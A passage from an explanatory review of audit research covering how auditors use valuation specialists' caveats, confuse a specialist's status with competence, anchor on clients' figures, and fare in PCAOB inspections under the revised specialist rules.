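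The type of preparer did have one effect that Griffith had not predicted. At a given level of credibility, 43% of auditors recommended adjusting an outside valuer's figure, while 22% recommended adjusting one by the client's own employee (p = 0.06). They did not consider the outsider's figure any less reasonable. Griffith suggests that auditors may find it less awkward to challenge a client when they can blame a third party. That is a guess, but it fits the weak link between seeing bias and acting on it. An auditor may hold back to protect the relationship with the client, and a clearer memo won't help with that.

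### The published version

The version published in *The Accounting Review*, a leading journal in the field, is *When Do Auditors Use Specialists' Work to Improve Problem Representations* (Griffith, 2018), and it has two experiments. In it, Griffith calls the caveat a "relational cue" because it draws attention to how the assumptions relate to each other. A problem representation is the auditor's mental picture of the estimate and how its parts fit together. It plays the role in this version that inferences play in the thesis.

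The main finding is still that the cue improved auditors' understanding of the estimate and their judgments about it only when something in the situation gave them a reason to use it. In the thesis, that reason was a preparer of doubtful credibility. The published work adds engagement risk, the risk that an audit poses to the accounting firm itself. Writing for the Wisconsin School of Business, Griffith describes both as indicators of risk and says that auditors seemed to make full use of the specialist's comment only when they had a red flag of this kind.

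A second reason for concern makes the result less likely to be a quirk of how participants rated one preparer, and broadens the explanation from distrust of a person to general alertness. The published abstract includes a claim about better judgments of estimates but none about recommending adjustments, where the thesis had its weakest evidence for the caveat.

### Caveats as a review practice

A caveat takes the specialist only one sentence, so even a modest benefit would justify it. But auditors seem to benefit from it mainly when they are already worried. Firms bring in specialists to find things that the team would miss, as Griffith points out, and this should not depend on whether the client looks risky. A warning is most needed when a credible client has a biased estimate, and in that case the caveat produced no improvement.

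The caveat probably works less well in real audits. Every participant who was given it received it intact, under its own heading at the end of a short memo, whereas a real audit team may skim past it or delete it. The experiment also can't show how many false alarms caveats cause, because every participant saw the same biased estimate, so an auditor who objected to everything would have scored very well. Before recommending caveats with confidence, one would want to know how auditors respond to the same sentence when the estimate as a whole is sound, as it can be when a client's cautious forecasts make up for two aggressive rates.

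Griffith suggests combining the caveat with another signal that raises concern, and asks whether the specialist or the auditors should do this. She also suggests that firms could set different requirements for specialists' memos depending on the client. Both ideas are meant to make the auditor more alert. A more direct remedy is to change several assumptions at once and recalculate the value. Some participants proposed this, and Griffith counted it as a sign of a valid concern, but the experiment did not test requiring it. For Black Bear, correcting the four aggressive assumptions together gives a value of about $577 million, which an auditor can see is below $590 million whatever they think of the preparer.

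## An experiment on status mistaken for competence

In Griffith's experiment, auditors' opinion of whoever prepared the client's number seemed to matter more than the specialist's warning, but she measured that opinion without controlling it. *Does Status Equal Substance?* (Gold, Kadous and Leiby, 2022) examined auditors' opinions of the audit firm's own specialist and controlled what they knew about him. Some auditors read about an ordinary valuer and others about one with impressive social connections, then both groups read the same memos.

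Status here means the respect that other people give someone. It often goes with competence, but a person can have one without the other. Auditors have to judge a specialist's competence before relying on the work, and they usually can't do so from the work itself. Seven auditors from the Dutch Big Four firms told Gold and colleagues that they look at the specialist's CV, LinkedIn page and professional registrations, and ask colleagues who have worked with the specialist. These sources mix evidence of competence with evidence of status. Senior staff usually make the assessment, a manager reviews it, and a partner signs it off.

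### Separating the two kinds of sign

To test whether auditors mistake status for competence, the researchers needed facts that suggest status but are weak evidence of competence. They surveyed 53 auditors at a Dutch Big Four firm, who had 15 years of experience on average. Each imagined working on a difficult valuation with an unfamiliar colleague, and rated what 13 facts would imply about that colleague on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

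| Fact about the colleague | Is knowledgeable | Commands respect | Would influence the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a relevant professional certificate | 5.92 | 5.06 | 5.49 |
| Is sought for advice at work | 4.45 | 5.53 | 4.85 |
| Sits on the board of a national charity | 3.09 | 5.57 | 4.42 |
| Socialises with political and business leaders | 3.21 | 5.11 | 4.51 |
| Is very self-confident | 3.34 | 5.21 | 4.81 |
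| Speaks first in a group | 3.11 | 5.00 | 4.85 |
| Plays tennis with the firm's leaders | 3.06 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

A seat on a charity board earned more respect than a professional certificate, but auditors did not think it showed any knowledge of valuation. The researchers signalled their specialist's high status with a charity board seat, social events, self-confidence and a habit of speaking first.

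The survey records what auditors believe about these traits. It can't show whether self-confident valuers are in fact better at valuation. One could argue that if auditors treat a trait as a sign of competence, it probably is one. Gold and colleagues answer this with another result from the survey, in which participants rated a female colleague lower than a male one on 9 of the 13 facts. Nobody should conclude from this that being male is a qualification. (The specialist in the experiments is always a man, to keep this bias out of the comparison.)

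### A discount rate for shopping centres

The main experiment involved 170 auditors from four firms in the Netherlands. They had 8.2 years of experience on average, and all had worked with specialists before. Their fictional client owned German shopping centres that made up 20% of its total assets, and valued them with a discount rate of 4.7%, lower than the rates the industry leaders used. Changing the rate by 0.1 percentage points would change the value of the properties by about 2.2%. The evidence was ambiguous but suggested that the client had picked a low rate to report a larger gain.

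Each participant then read about a valuation specialist at their firm whom they had never met. In the moderate-status version, he had a normal work history and about as much experience at the firm as the participant, and a colleague reported nothing unusual. The high-status version added the four status traits to the same facts.

The researchers crossed these two descriptions with three versions of his memo:

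- In the first, he agreed with the client and supported his view well. He had done his own analysis of the discount rate, and calculated that growing competition from online shops could add at most 0.05 percentage points. He accepted any rate from 4.7% to 5.8%, which put the client at the very bottom of his reasonable range.
- In the second, he agreed and gave the same range, but with weak support. He had only reviewed the client's analysis, which included some improvised adjustments that he thought "may be justified", and he put no number on the effect of competition.
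- In the third, he disagreed and supported his view well. He had again done his own analysis, and his range of 5.3% to 6.5% excluded the client's rate.

Participants rated the specialist's competence and influence from 0 to 10. They also gave the discount rate they found most reasonable and the lowest they would accept. A higher rate means a lower property value and a tougher line with the client.

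| Memo | Specialist's status | Competence | Influence | Most reasonable rate | Lowest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, strong support | Moderate | 5.21 | 4.68 | 5.38% | 4.94% |
| Agrees, strong support | High | 5.89 | 6.23 | 5.44% | 4.91% |
| Agrees, weak support | Moderate | 5.23 | 5.29 | 5.39% | 4.88% |
| Agrees, weak support | High | 5.60 | 6.10 | 5.65% | 4.93% |
| Disagrees, strong support | Moderate | 6.07 | 5.52 | 5.76% | 5.21% |
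| Disagrees, strong support | High | 6.75 | 7.34 | 5.99% | 5.48% |

Status raised competence ratings by about 0.6 points on average and influence ratings by about 1.4, both statistically significant effects. Experienced auditors were no less affected than junior ones. The effect on competence ratings is modest, but it comes from four facts that auditors in the survey did not consider evidence of knowledge.

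The competence ratings also depended on the memo, but more on whether it agreed with the client than on whether the specialist had done his own analysis. A moderate-status specialist who agreed with the client scored 5.21 if he had done his own analysis and 5.23 if he had skipped it. Disagreeing with the client raised his score to 6.07, higher than the high-status specialist's score for agreeing.

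### A strong ally against the client

When the specialist disagreed with the client, status made auditors tougher. The rate they found most reasonable rose from 5.76% to 5.99%. By the case's rule of thumb, that increase lowers the properties' value by roughly another 5%, or 1% of the client's total assets. The lowest rate they would accept rose from 5.21%, just below the specialist's range, to 5.48%, inside it. Both differences are significant on one-tailed tests (p = 0.02).

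Almost all of this effect came from the less experienced auditors. Among seniors and staff, the rate they judged most reasonable rose from 5.65% to 6.05%. Among managers and partners, it rose only from 5.87% to 5.90%. These groups had only 12 to 17 people each, so the contrast is uncertain. It makes sense, though, because junior auditors have more to fear from a dispute with a client and more to gain from an impressive ally.

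Gold and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect of status on the rate auditors chose was explained by their ratings of the specialist's influence, and how much by their ratings of his competence. When he disagreed with the client, the influence ratings explained the effect, and the competence ratings had no detectable connection with the rates. When he agreed and gave good reasons, the competence ratings explained it instead, and status moved auditors slightly towards the client's low rate. Auditors seem to have used his competence as a reason to accept the client's number and his influence as a reason to challenge it.

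The harmful half of this result is much harder to see in the auditors' decisions. With a well-supported agreeing memo, auditors chose an average of 5.44% for the high-status specialist and 5.38% for the moderate-status one, so status did not make them more lenient overall. The estimate of the separate paths also depends on ratings that participants gave after reading the memo, and the scores for disagreement show that the memo affected those ratings. The experiment gives good evidence that status inflates judgments of competence, but only weak evidence that the inflated judgments lead to worse audits.

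The half of the experiment where deference helped also has a limitation. The specialist who disagreed with the client always had good reasons. The researchers left out a version with weak reasons because they thought auditors would hardly ever challenge a client on that basis. Auditors followed the specialist partly out of deference, which worked out well because he was right. We don't know whether they would also have backed a high-status specialist with a poor objection.

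High-status specialists may also raise fewer objections to begin with. Knechel and Leiby (2016), in *If You Want My Advice*, studied the consultants that audit teams ask about estimates. When the more knowledgeable consultants were seeking status, they gave less contrary advice and recommended narrower ranges, but in a way that did not go against what management wanted. Wanting status is different from having it, but a specialist who gained status by being agreeable won't be much help to auditors.

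### Weak work from an impressive specialist

Auditors who received the poorly supported memo stayed further from the client's 4.7% when the specialist had high status. The rate they considered most reasonable was 5.65% for the high-status specialist and 5.39% for the moderate-status one, while the lowest rate they would accept hardly differed. Gold and colleagues had predicted that these auditors would give the high-status specialist the benefit of the doubt and move closer to the client's rate.

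The researchers suspected a backlash, in which people expect more of an impressive expert and punish him when he disappoints. They tested this on 41 auditors from a smaller Dutch firm. The auditors first saw only the specialist's conclusion that the client's rate was reasonable, and chose their own rates. Then they read the weak memo, chose again, and rated how far they agreed that the specialist was competent, reliable and likeable, that they trusted him, and that they had taken his advice. The average of the five answers was 5.1 for the high-status specialist and 5.9 for the moderate-status one (p = 0.04). The auditors also rated the quality of the same memo lower when it came from the high-status specialist (4.1 instead of 5.2).

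This fits a backlash, but there are other possible explanations. Competence was the only one of the five items on which auditors did not rate the two specialists significantly differently, so they don't seem to have concluded that the impressive man was bad at his job. They trusted and liked him less. Perhaps they were put off by a man who always speaks first and mixes with politicians, and would have been even if his memo had been good. No group read a good memo, so the results can't rule that out.

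A further test with 42 auditors gives slight support to the idea that people hold impressive experts to a higher standard. The specialist had either a valuation certificate or a doctorate in electrical engineering, which is impressive but irrelevant to valuing shopping centres. The doctorate reduced his credibility only when he also had high status, which fits that idea, but each version had only about ten readers. The abstract of the published paper, *Does Status Equal Substance?* (2024), mentions neither the failed prediction nor the backlash.

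### Can auditors tell the difference when prompted?

According to both versions of the abstract, auditors stop confusing status with competence when "prompted to separate the constructs". The prompt was a new fact about the specialist, not an instruction to keep the two apart. In the main experiment, auditors judged the specialist, learned the new fact, and rated him again. Some learned that he had a valuation or financial analyst's certificate, and others that he played tennis with senior partners.

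The certificate raised his competence rating by about 1.2 points on average, while the tennis lowered it by about 0.2. So auditors can recognise a mere sign of status when they see it alone and have just been asked about competence. In the first round, the same kind of fact raised their ratings when it appeared among others in a description of the man.

The data don't fully support Gold and colleagues' claim that auditors "correct" their judgments once they become aware of the status signs. If auditors had corrected the earlier inflation, those who first read the high-status description should have taken back about 0.6 points. They took back about 0.3 after reading the tennis fact, and with 25 people in the comparison, even this may be chance. Declining to add credit for tennis is also easier than withdrawing credit already given for the charity board.

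The tennis also raised the most reasonable discount rate by about 0.1 percentage points, and the certificate lowered it by about 0.05. Gold and colleagues conclude that auditors rely on status when deciding how hard to press the client, even though they know it isn't evidence of competence. But the tennis raised the rate by 0.09 points even when the specialist had agreed with the client. Relying on him more should have made auditors more lenient in that case. Learning that a disagreeing specialist was certified should have made them firmer, and it didn't. Auditors clearly reacted to something other than competence in this round, but influence doesn't explain the pattern very well.

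### Standing as evidence of skill

Someone who can't judge the work has to judge the worker, which is reasonable when they rely on good signs of competence. A valuation certificate is one such sign, because it requires study, an exam and often years of practice. In the experiment, however, poor signs also influenced judgments. An AI system's fluency may sway a rater in the same way, though an experiment on human valuers can't show that.

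Auditing rules may make auditors more likely to confuse status with competence. PCAOB's *AS 1210*, which covers specialists hired from outside the audit firm, tells auditors to consider certificates, experience and the specialist's "reputation and standing" in the field. IESBA's *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025), staff guidance on the international ethics code for accountants, also lists reputation as a sign of competence and public recognition as a sign of reputation. An auditor who follows this advice looks for evidence of status and records it as evidence of competence.

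The advice has some merit. Standing among other valuers is much better evidence of competence than a seat on a charity board, and the survey participants thought that being sought for advice at work is a better sign of knowledge than any of the social traits. But the advice only works if auditors can distinguish professional standing from social standing, and the first round of the experiment suggests that they don't do this unprompted.

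Under the PCAOB standard, how closely an auditor must review a specialist's work depends partly on the specialist's skill. An auditor who overrates an impressive specialist may therefore read the memo less closely and miss the weak reasoning that would have corrected the impression. Gold and colleagues did not test this, since all their participants were given the memo. Judgments of competence will also matter more internationally under amendments from the IAASB (2026), which bar auditors from using an expert's work at all if they conclude that the expert lacks the necessary competence. The amendments apply to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

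Gold and colleagues suggest that auditors should assess signs of status and signs of competence in two separate steps. This would take almost no effort, and the tennis result gives some reason to think auditors could do it. But Gold and colleagues did not test this approach, and it might have a drawback. If junior auditors became less impressed by a high-status specialist, they could also become less willing to support him when he is right and the client is wrong.

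## Anchoring on the client's number

The auditors in the shopping-centre experiment knew the client had used a discount rate of 4.7% before they named their own. Auditors of estimates are nearly always in this position, because the client prepares the accounts first. *Management Engaged vs. Employed Valuation Specialist*, an experiment on how auditors plan tests of fair values, reports that Earley, Hoffman and Joe call the auditor the "second mover". A second mover risks anchoring, which means keeping their own estimate too close to the first number they saw.

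Auditors can also end up at the client's figure without any distortion in their thinking, if their method doesn't require them to produce another figure. Interviews are good evidence about auditors' methods, and experiments are good evidence about their thinking.

### Starting from the client's model

US auditing rules offer three ways to test an estimate. The auditor can test how the client arrived at it, build a separate estimate for comparison, or look at later events, such as a sale of the asset, that show what it was worth. Auditors may combine these.

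In *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (2015), Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous report that auditors overwhelmingly choose to test the details of the client's estimate. The steps their interviewees described, and the words they used, suggested that auditors check the estimate piece by piece rather than judging it as a whole. In the goodwill example, such an auditor might trace the cash forecast to a budget, get a valuer's approval for the discount rate and recalculate the spreadsheet without asking whether $100 million is a believable price for the business.

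The interviewees reported problems that fit this picture. Auditors failed to notice when an estimate conflicted with the company's other data or with conditions outside the company. They also relied too much on specialists to identify, evaluate and challenge the critical assumptions. Drawing on the same interviews, Randle (2022) adds in a literature review, *An Examination of the Impact of Control Risk, Negotiation, and Pricing Specialists*, that auditors may skip the recommended step of considering whether the client's model needs additional factors. Checking the factors already in the model won't reveal a missing one.

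Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous blame institutions more than individual auditors, who they think try in good faith to be sceptical but are hindered by convention. Piece-by-piece checking works well for invoices and bank balances, where each item is right or wrong. They argue that firms extended it to estimates because it was already an accepted way to audit, and that auditing standards, firm policies and the way regulators inspect files have kept it in place. The split of knowledge between auditors and specialists makes the problem worse.

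This is plausible, but auditors could behave the same way because a separate valuation takes time and skills that they may not have. Interviews can't easily distinguish the two explanations, and they can't show how many wrong figures the auditors missed.

A survey of audit partners by Glover, Taylor and Wu, summarised by Randle, suggests that practice depends on the kind of asset. For securities, auditors often use pricing services, which are companies that sell estimated prices for investments that rarely trade. The choice depends mainly on the security and on the audit firm's resources and policies. The partners found assets such as goodwill harder to audit, because there is little market information and managers often know little about valuation. For these assets, audit teams have in-house specialists evaluate the most subjective parts of the client's estimate. Auditors can therefore often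 buy an outside figure for securities fairly cheaply, but for goodwill they have to build their own or do without.

### A rate inside the range

An invented example shows how much the choice of method can matter. A client owns an asset that will bring in $10 million a year forever. Its value is the yearly cash divided by the discount rate. The client uses 9%, which gives $111.1 million. The audit firm's valuer accepts any rate from 9% to 12%. The middle of that range, 10.5%, gives $95.2 million, and 12% gives $83.3 million.

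An auditor who tests the client's estimate asks whether 9% falls inside the range. It does, so the client's $111.1 million valuation stands. That is $15.9 million more than the value at the middle of the range, or over three times materiality if materiality is $5 million. The accounts now contain the highest value the valuer would accept, even though the auditor has made no reasoning error and may never have felt drawn to the client's number.

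The test would also have passed a client that used 12%. A client could use 12% one year and 9% the next, adding $27.8 million to the asset's value without any change in the business, and each year's rate would pass when tested alone.

Now suppose the auditor first settles on 10.5% and only then looks at the client's figure. The gap of $15.9 million demands an explanation. The auditor still can't call 9% wrong, because the valuer accepts it, but the client now has to give reasons for choosing the lowest rate in the range. (A client can do the same with several assumptions at once, as Black Bear did.)

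The client keeps much of this advantage even when its rate falls outside the range. At 8% the asset would be worth $125 million. Correcting that to the nearest acceptable value lowers it by $13.9 million, while correcting it to the middle of the range lowers it by $29.8 million. In *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* (2014), auditors measured the adjustment from the nearest end of the range. US auditing rules define the error this way when the auditor has a range, so the choice need not reflect timidity. An auditor who demanded the midpoint would need better evidence than the range itself.

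### Anchoring in the laboratory

Psychologists often study anchoring with numbers that carry no information. Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, tried this with practising auditors. They asked some whether significant fraud by top management occurs at more than 10 in every 1,000 companies audited by the largest firms, and asked others whether it occurs at more than 200. Each auditor then gave their own estimate. Those who had read 10 estimated about 17 on average, and those who had read 200 about 43.

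A year later, Kinney and Uecker published results for two tasks that are closer to audit work. In analytical review, an auditor works out what a balance should be and compares it with the client's records. In compliance testing, the auditor checks a sample of transactions to infer how often the client's staff break the company's controls. The audit seniors in the experiment made judgments consistent with anchoring in both tasks. The American accountants' institute used the compliance results in drafting its standard on audit sampling.

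Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013) report in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance* that several later experiments on analytical review also found that auditors who know the client's balance make estimates closer to it. Those experiments measured only the estimates, and Pike and colleagues wanted to know whether the auditors would go on to miss an error.

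In one experiment, 59 audit seniors from a Big Four firm used three years of a client's past accounts to estimate this year's gross profit, which is sales minus the cost of the goods sold. Of the 59, 31 also had the client's unaudited figures for the current year, while the other 28 had to make their estimates before seeing them. The client reported a gross profit of $20.0 million, which was $1.0 million too high because managers had not adjusted planned production costs to match actual costs. From the past accounts alone, an auditor would probably have expected $18.0 million to $18.8 million.

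Everyone then saw the client's figures, and a manager in the case asked them to investigate the increase. The seniors received five possible explanations, two innocent and three involving an error, with the results of one audit test for each.

| | Saw the client's figures first | Estimated first |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of gross profit | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| Client's figure is reasonable, before the investigation (1–10) | 6.52 | 4.29 |
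| Likelihood of the innocent explanations (1–10) | 6.58 | 5.81 |
| Ranked the test of the true cause as most relevant | 6 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
| Chose the true cause | 4 of 31 (13%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Client's figure is reasonable, after the investigation (1–10) | 6.16 | 5.14 |

The two groups differed greatly in how often they found the cause. The auditors who had seen the client's figures first did slightly worse than guessing among the five explanations, which would be right 20% of the time. About 65% of them chose an innocent explanation. They found the innocent explanations more convincing than the other auditors did, but didn't consider the error explanations significantly less likely.

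The effect on the final verdict is much weaker, with the two averages differing by one point on a ten-point scale (p = 0.05 on a one-tailed test). Even the auditors who estimated first ended near the middle of the scale. They rated the client's figure as more reasonable than they had before investigating, although more than half of them had just identified an accounting error. Griffith's auditors similarly saw bias in Black Bear's estimate but did not ask for an adjustment. Working without the client's figure seems to help auditors find a problem more than it helps them act on it.

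The experiment differed from a real audit in that the participants had never met the client, had no deadline, and did not have to think of explanations themselves. In practice, a reviewer might also catch some of their mistakes. Gross profit is also simpler than a valuation, so applying the result to discount rates requires a further inference.

### Why the first number sticks

The traditional explanation of anchoring is that people start from the number they have seen, move away from it, and stop too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence of the one-way movement this explanation requires (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*). Pike and colleagues favour a different theory, selective accessibility, in which a number brings to mind facts that fit it, and these facts then influence what the person looks for and believes.

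Their own results fit this theory fairly well. The gap in the final verdicts largely disappeared once they controlled for how the auditors had judged the true cause and the evidence for it. Among auditors who recognised the most relevant test, only two of the six who had seen the client's figures first went on to choose the true cause, compared with 14 of the 16 who had estimated first. These groups are tiny. If the theory is right, though, telling auditors to move further from the client's number won't help much, because the evidence they have in mind already favours it. Earlier studies also found that auditors who knew the client's balance requested additional information as often as those who didn't, so a reviewer could not spot the problem by counting requests.

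The effect is stronger in some tasks than in others. In *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement*, Presutti (1995) asked auditors from accounting firms and a government audit service to estimate the error rate in a population of items. Adding the previous year's information seemed to weaken the anchor by making participants less confident that the sample's error rate was acceptable for the whole population. By contrast, Pike and colleagues report that in Biggs and Wild's experiment on analytical review, the client's balance pulled auditors' estimates toward it regardless of how much prior-year information they had. Perhaps auditors find it easier to doubt a small sample than a balance the client has formally recorded.

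*Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments* (Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker, 2021) again found anchoring, this time among 85 auditors in Switzerland. Auditors who already knew about such biases anchored less, and experience and the size of the audit firm also made a difference. But the tasks were simple, and the auditors brought this knowledge with them, so those who had it may be more careful people in general.

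There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors' Assessment of Client Risk* uses audit records to argue that auditors act more conservatively when a client looks risky compared with others, even after controlling for the client's actual risk. This suggests that benchmarks influence real audits. But the benchmark in this study is other companies' risk, and the study does not test whether auditors stay close to a client's own valuation.

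### Drawn to what is easy to check

A client gives an auditor evidence as well as a final figure, and the form of that evidence can influence which parts of the estimate the auditor tests. In *Use of High Quantification Evidence in Fair Value Audits*, Joe, Vandervelde and Wu (2017) varied how heavily the client's evidence relied on numbers and how risky the client's control environment was, meaning how far auditors could trust the company's own checks. The auditors then planned their tests of a fair value.

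Joe and colleagues found that when evidence was heavily quantified, auditors gave a smaller share of their planned work to the subjective inputs, which most needed judgment. According to Randle, auditors did this when the evidence was highly quantitative and the control environment was risky, which is when a client's judgments deserve the most scrutiny.

In the invented example, the client could support its $10 million a year with hundreds of contracts and a detailed spreadsheet. Checking them would take an audit team days and produce a thick file. The team might well find no mistakes and still know nothing more about whether 9% was the right discount rate. The file would also look good to a reviewer, who can see that someone matched contracts to a spreadsheet but not how hard anyone thought about the rate.

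The result concerns the share of planned work, so an auditor who responds to more numbers by adding tests of them will give the subjective inputs a smaller share without spending any less time on them. Plans also don't show whether auditors would have missed an error. Still, audit budgets are limited, and time spent on a spreadsheet often leaves less for the discount rate.

Knowledge of valuation may reduce the problem. In *Management Engaged vs. Employed Valuation Specialist*, when the client had hired an outside valuer, auditors with more expertise in fair values planned a larger share of tests that require judgment rather than merely confirm the client's data. The researchers could not assign expertise at random, so these auditors may have differed in other ways too. But it makes sense that people test what they know how to test, and most auditors know much more about contracts than about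 discount rates.

### When closeness to the client is reasonable

Auditors have good reason to give the client's figure some weight, because managers know their business better than an auditor does. In Joyce and Biddle's experiment, the numbers 10 and 200 carried no useful information, and the choice between them moved the average estimate by only about 14% of the difference between the two numbers. In the gross profit experiment, auditors who saw the client's figures gave estimates about 85% of the way from the other auditors' average to the client's number. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so wide that the 85% probably includes some sensible learning as well as anchoring.

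The client's figures also gave the auditors useful information. Those who saw them first had the client's unaudited gross profit and other results for the year, while those who estimated first had to project from past years. The correct gross profit was about $19.0 million. The auditors who estimated first were on average $0.9 million too low and those who had seen the client's figures were $0.7 million too high, so estimating first did not bring the average closer to the correct figure.

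Estimating first could also have caused false alarms. If the client had reported the correct $19.0 million, the typical auditor's estimate in this group would still have differed from it by $0.9 million, nearly as much as the error Pike and colleagues had planted. They included no version with correct accounts, so nobody knows how many of these auditors would have wrongly challenged the client.

Separate valuations of assets like goodwill are even less certain. *An Analysis of Auditors' Perceptions Related to Fair Value Estimates* quotes Christensen and colleagues' finding that the uncertainty in some companies' estimates could have effects up to 50 times typical materiality. An auditor's own model is subject to the same uncertainty about the future, and it may need data that the auditor can't get. Stuber notes from field studies that outside parties are sometimes unable or unwilling to provide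 detail about the data in their models.

How close an auditor should stay to the client therefore depends on how accurate each estimate is and whether the client's tends to lean one way. Suppose, in the invented example, that the client's valuations typically miss by $6 million and the auditor's by $12 million, with independent errors that lean neither way. The best combination weights each figure by one over its squared error, which gives the client's figure 80% of the weight:

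0.8 × $111.1 million + 0.2 × $95.2 million = $107.9 million

That result is the best use of the two figures, though an observer might call it anchored. But if clients in this position usually overstate by $10 million, the auditor should first subtract $10 million from the client's figure. The combined value then falls to $99.9 million, much closer to the auditor's own figure.

Accounting estimates do tend to be biased. In *Audit Focus*, guidance on auditing estimates, PCAOB staff describe them as susceptible to management bias because they involve subjective assumptions. And auditors sometimes stick to earlier judgments for reasons that clearly aren't learning. Majors, in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, describes an earlier finding that auditors were more likely to keep last year's risk ratings, even for risks that had changed, when the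 new form already had them filled in. Auditors given a blank form could still look up the old ratings in a separate file, so only the ratings' place on the form can explain the difference.

But auditors don't always stay near the client's figure. In the shopping-centre experiment, even auditors whose specialist agreed with the client preferred, on average, a discount rate clearly higher than the client's, perhaps because they could compare the client's rate with the industry leaders' rates.

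Learning from the client's figure is harder to defend when the auditor's estimate is supposed to check that figure. If the auditor used the client's $111.1 million to arrive at $107.9 million, the small gap is weak evidence that the client is right. Pike and colleagues call this circular reasoning. The auditor would do better to record the $95.2 million first, ask the client to explain the difference from its own figure, and then decide how much weight to give the client's figure. The accuracy of the client's past estimates would help with that decision, but the auditor can't learn it by asking whether 9% falls inside a range.

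## What regulators found when they checked the auditors

Experimenters know which error they planted, but they use invented clients, whereas inspectors read the files of real audits. The PCAOB's inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, look closely at parts of each, and record a deficiency where the auditor lacked the evidence or skipped the procedures that the rules require. They judge the audit work and don't value the client's assets themselves, so the accounts may be right even when the audit was deficient.

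### More specialists, more deficiencies

In inspection data for 2006 to 2018, Zimmerman and colleagues found that deficiencies were more common in audits that made heavier use of in-house specialists. Two other measures gave no sign that specialists made audits worse. Heavier use was not associated with more restatements, in which a company reissues its accounts to correct an error, or with larger "discretionary accruals". Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash. Researchers estimate the normal level for a company of that kind and treat the rest as a rough sign that managers have manipulated the figures.

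Firms send specialists to large clients with complex estimates, where an audit is more likely to fall short whoever does it. To see how much this can distort a comparison, suppose specialists reduce the deficiency rate from 40% to 30% in hard audits and from 10% to 5% in simple ones, and firms use them mostly in the hard ones.

| | With specialists | Deficient | Without specialists | Deficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
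| Hard audits | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Simple audits | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All audits | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

Specialists help in both kinds of audit here, yet the audits that use them have more deficiencies overall. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing clients of similar size and complexity, but they can't remove it, because an audit partner may call in a specialist for reasons that aren't recorded in any database, such as a finance director's evasive answers.

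Using a specialist also gives an audit team more ways to break the rules. The team has to brief the specialist, agree who tests what and review the result, and an inspector can find fault with each step. A team that judges the discount rate itself can't be faulted on these steps, even if its judgment is worse.

Still, selection may not explain everything. The working-paper version, *What Are the Determinants and Consequences of Auditor’s Use of In-House Specialists?*, reports that the link with deficiencies was weaker when the team was more experienced or coordinated more with its specialists. The paper presents its results as support for academics and regulators who argue that auditors may not supervise specialists properly. The results also fit what specialists said in interviews about having little contact with the team at some stages. But teams that coordinate well are probably better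 at other parts of an audit too, so the finding doesn't prove that more coordination would have prevented the deficiencies.

The paper also concludes that financial reporting quality does not suffer when auditors use more specialists, but the data don't support so strong a claim. A company restates its accounts only after someone finds an error and establishes that it was one, which is difficult when the error is a discount rate that was slightly too low. In the earlier example of the asset worth $111.1 million at a 9% discount rate, the client chose the most favourable rate its auditor's valuer would accept. If the auditor documents the test properly, an inspector will find nothing missing and the company will never restate. Discretionary accruals are a crude measure as well. Finding no link between specialist use and either measure makes large harm less likely, but it can't rule out a steady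 bias towards the client's numbers.

Companies were more likely to write down goodwill when their auditors used specialists more. The specialists may have given auditors the arguments they needed to insist on a loss, or auditors may have called them in because the goodwill already looked doubtful. The study also found that specialists made audits less profitable for audit firms. According to the working paper, audit fees rose with specialist use, so clients evidently paid only part of the extra cost. Audit firms therefore have a financial reason to ask for less of a specialist's time than a difficult estimate needs.

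The study also found that specialists seemed to be more effective when members of the client's board had accounting expertise. An informed board may ask the auditor better questions about an estimate, or it may hire better finance staff.

A companion study, *Auditor-Employed Tax Experts and Audit Quality*, by Zimmerman, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, shows the selection problem more starkly. It used PCAOB data on the tax experts who help audit teams and account for about 5% of audit hours on average. Where these experts did more of the work, companies had more tax-related restatements and more serious weaknesses in their controls over tax. The experts probably did not cause these errors. Zimmerman and colleagues think that the experts uncover more weaknesses in controls but do not remove the risk of a misstatement. Clients with complicated taxes also need more help and make more mistakes.

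### What the rules now ask

The PCAOB rewrote its rules on specialists and on estimates together in December 2018, and the new rules apply to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020. The PCAOB (2018) justified the new rules on specialists by saying that an auditor who oversees a specialist poorly might miss a material misstatement.

The old standard on specialists required fairly little of auditors. It made the specialist responsible for the methods and assumptions. The auditor had to understand them, test the data the client had supplied, and consider whether the findings supported the accounts. An auditor could comply without ever deciding whether a 10% discount rate was reasonable. Griffith's interviewees worked under this standard, so the rules permitted some of the deference they described.

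The new rules depend on who brought in the specialist. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2020), which represents US audit firms, the PCAOB added an appendix to each of its standards on audit evidence and supervision. It also rewrote its specialist standard, AS 1210, to cover only outside specialists hired by the auditor.

| Specialist | Rule | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The client's, whether an employee or an outside firm | AS 1105, Appendix A | Assess the specialist's skill and ties to the client, test the client's data, and evaluate the methods and significant assumptions |
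| The audit firm's employee | AS 1201, Appendix C | Tell the specialist what the work is for, agree who tests what, and review whether the work supports the conclusion |
| An outside specialist whom the audit firm hires | AS 1210 | Assess skill and objectivity, then brief the specialist and review the work in much the same way |

The PCAOB's *AS 1201* makes the partner in charge of an audit responsible for supervising everyone on it. The work of all three kinds of specialist needs closer review when the risk of a material error is higher and when more depends on that work. For example, a valuer's opinion on a large, doubtful goodwill balance needs closer review than an actuary's opinion on a small pension plan.

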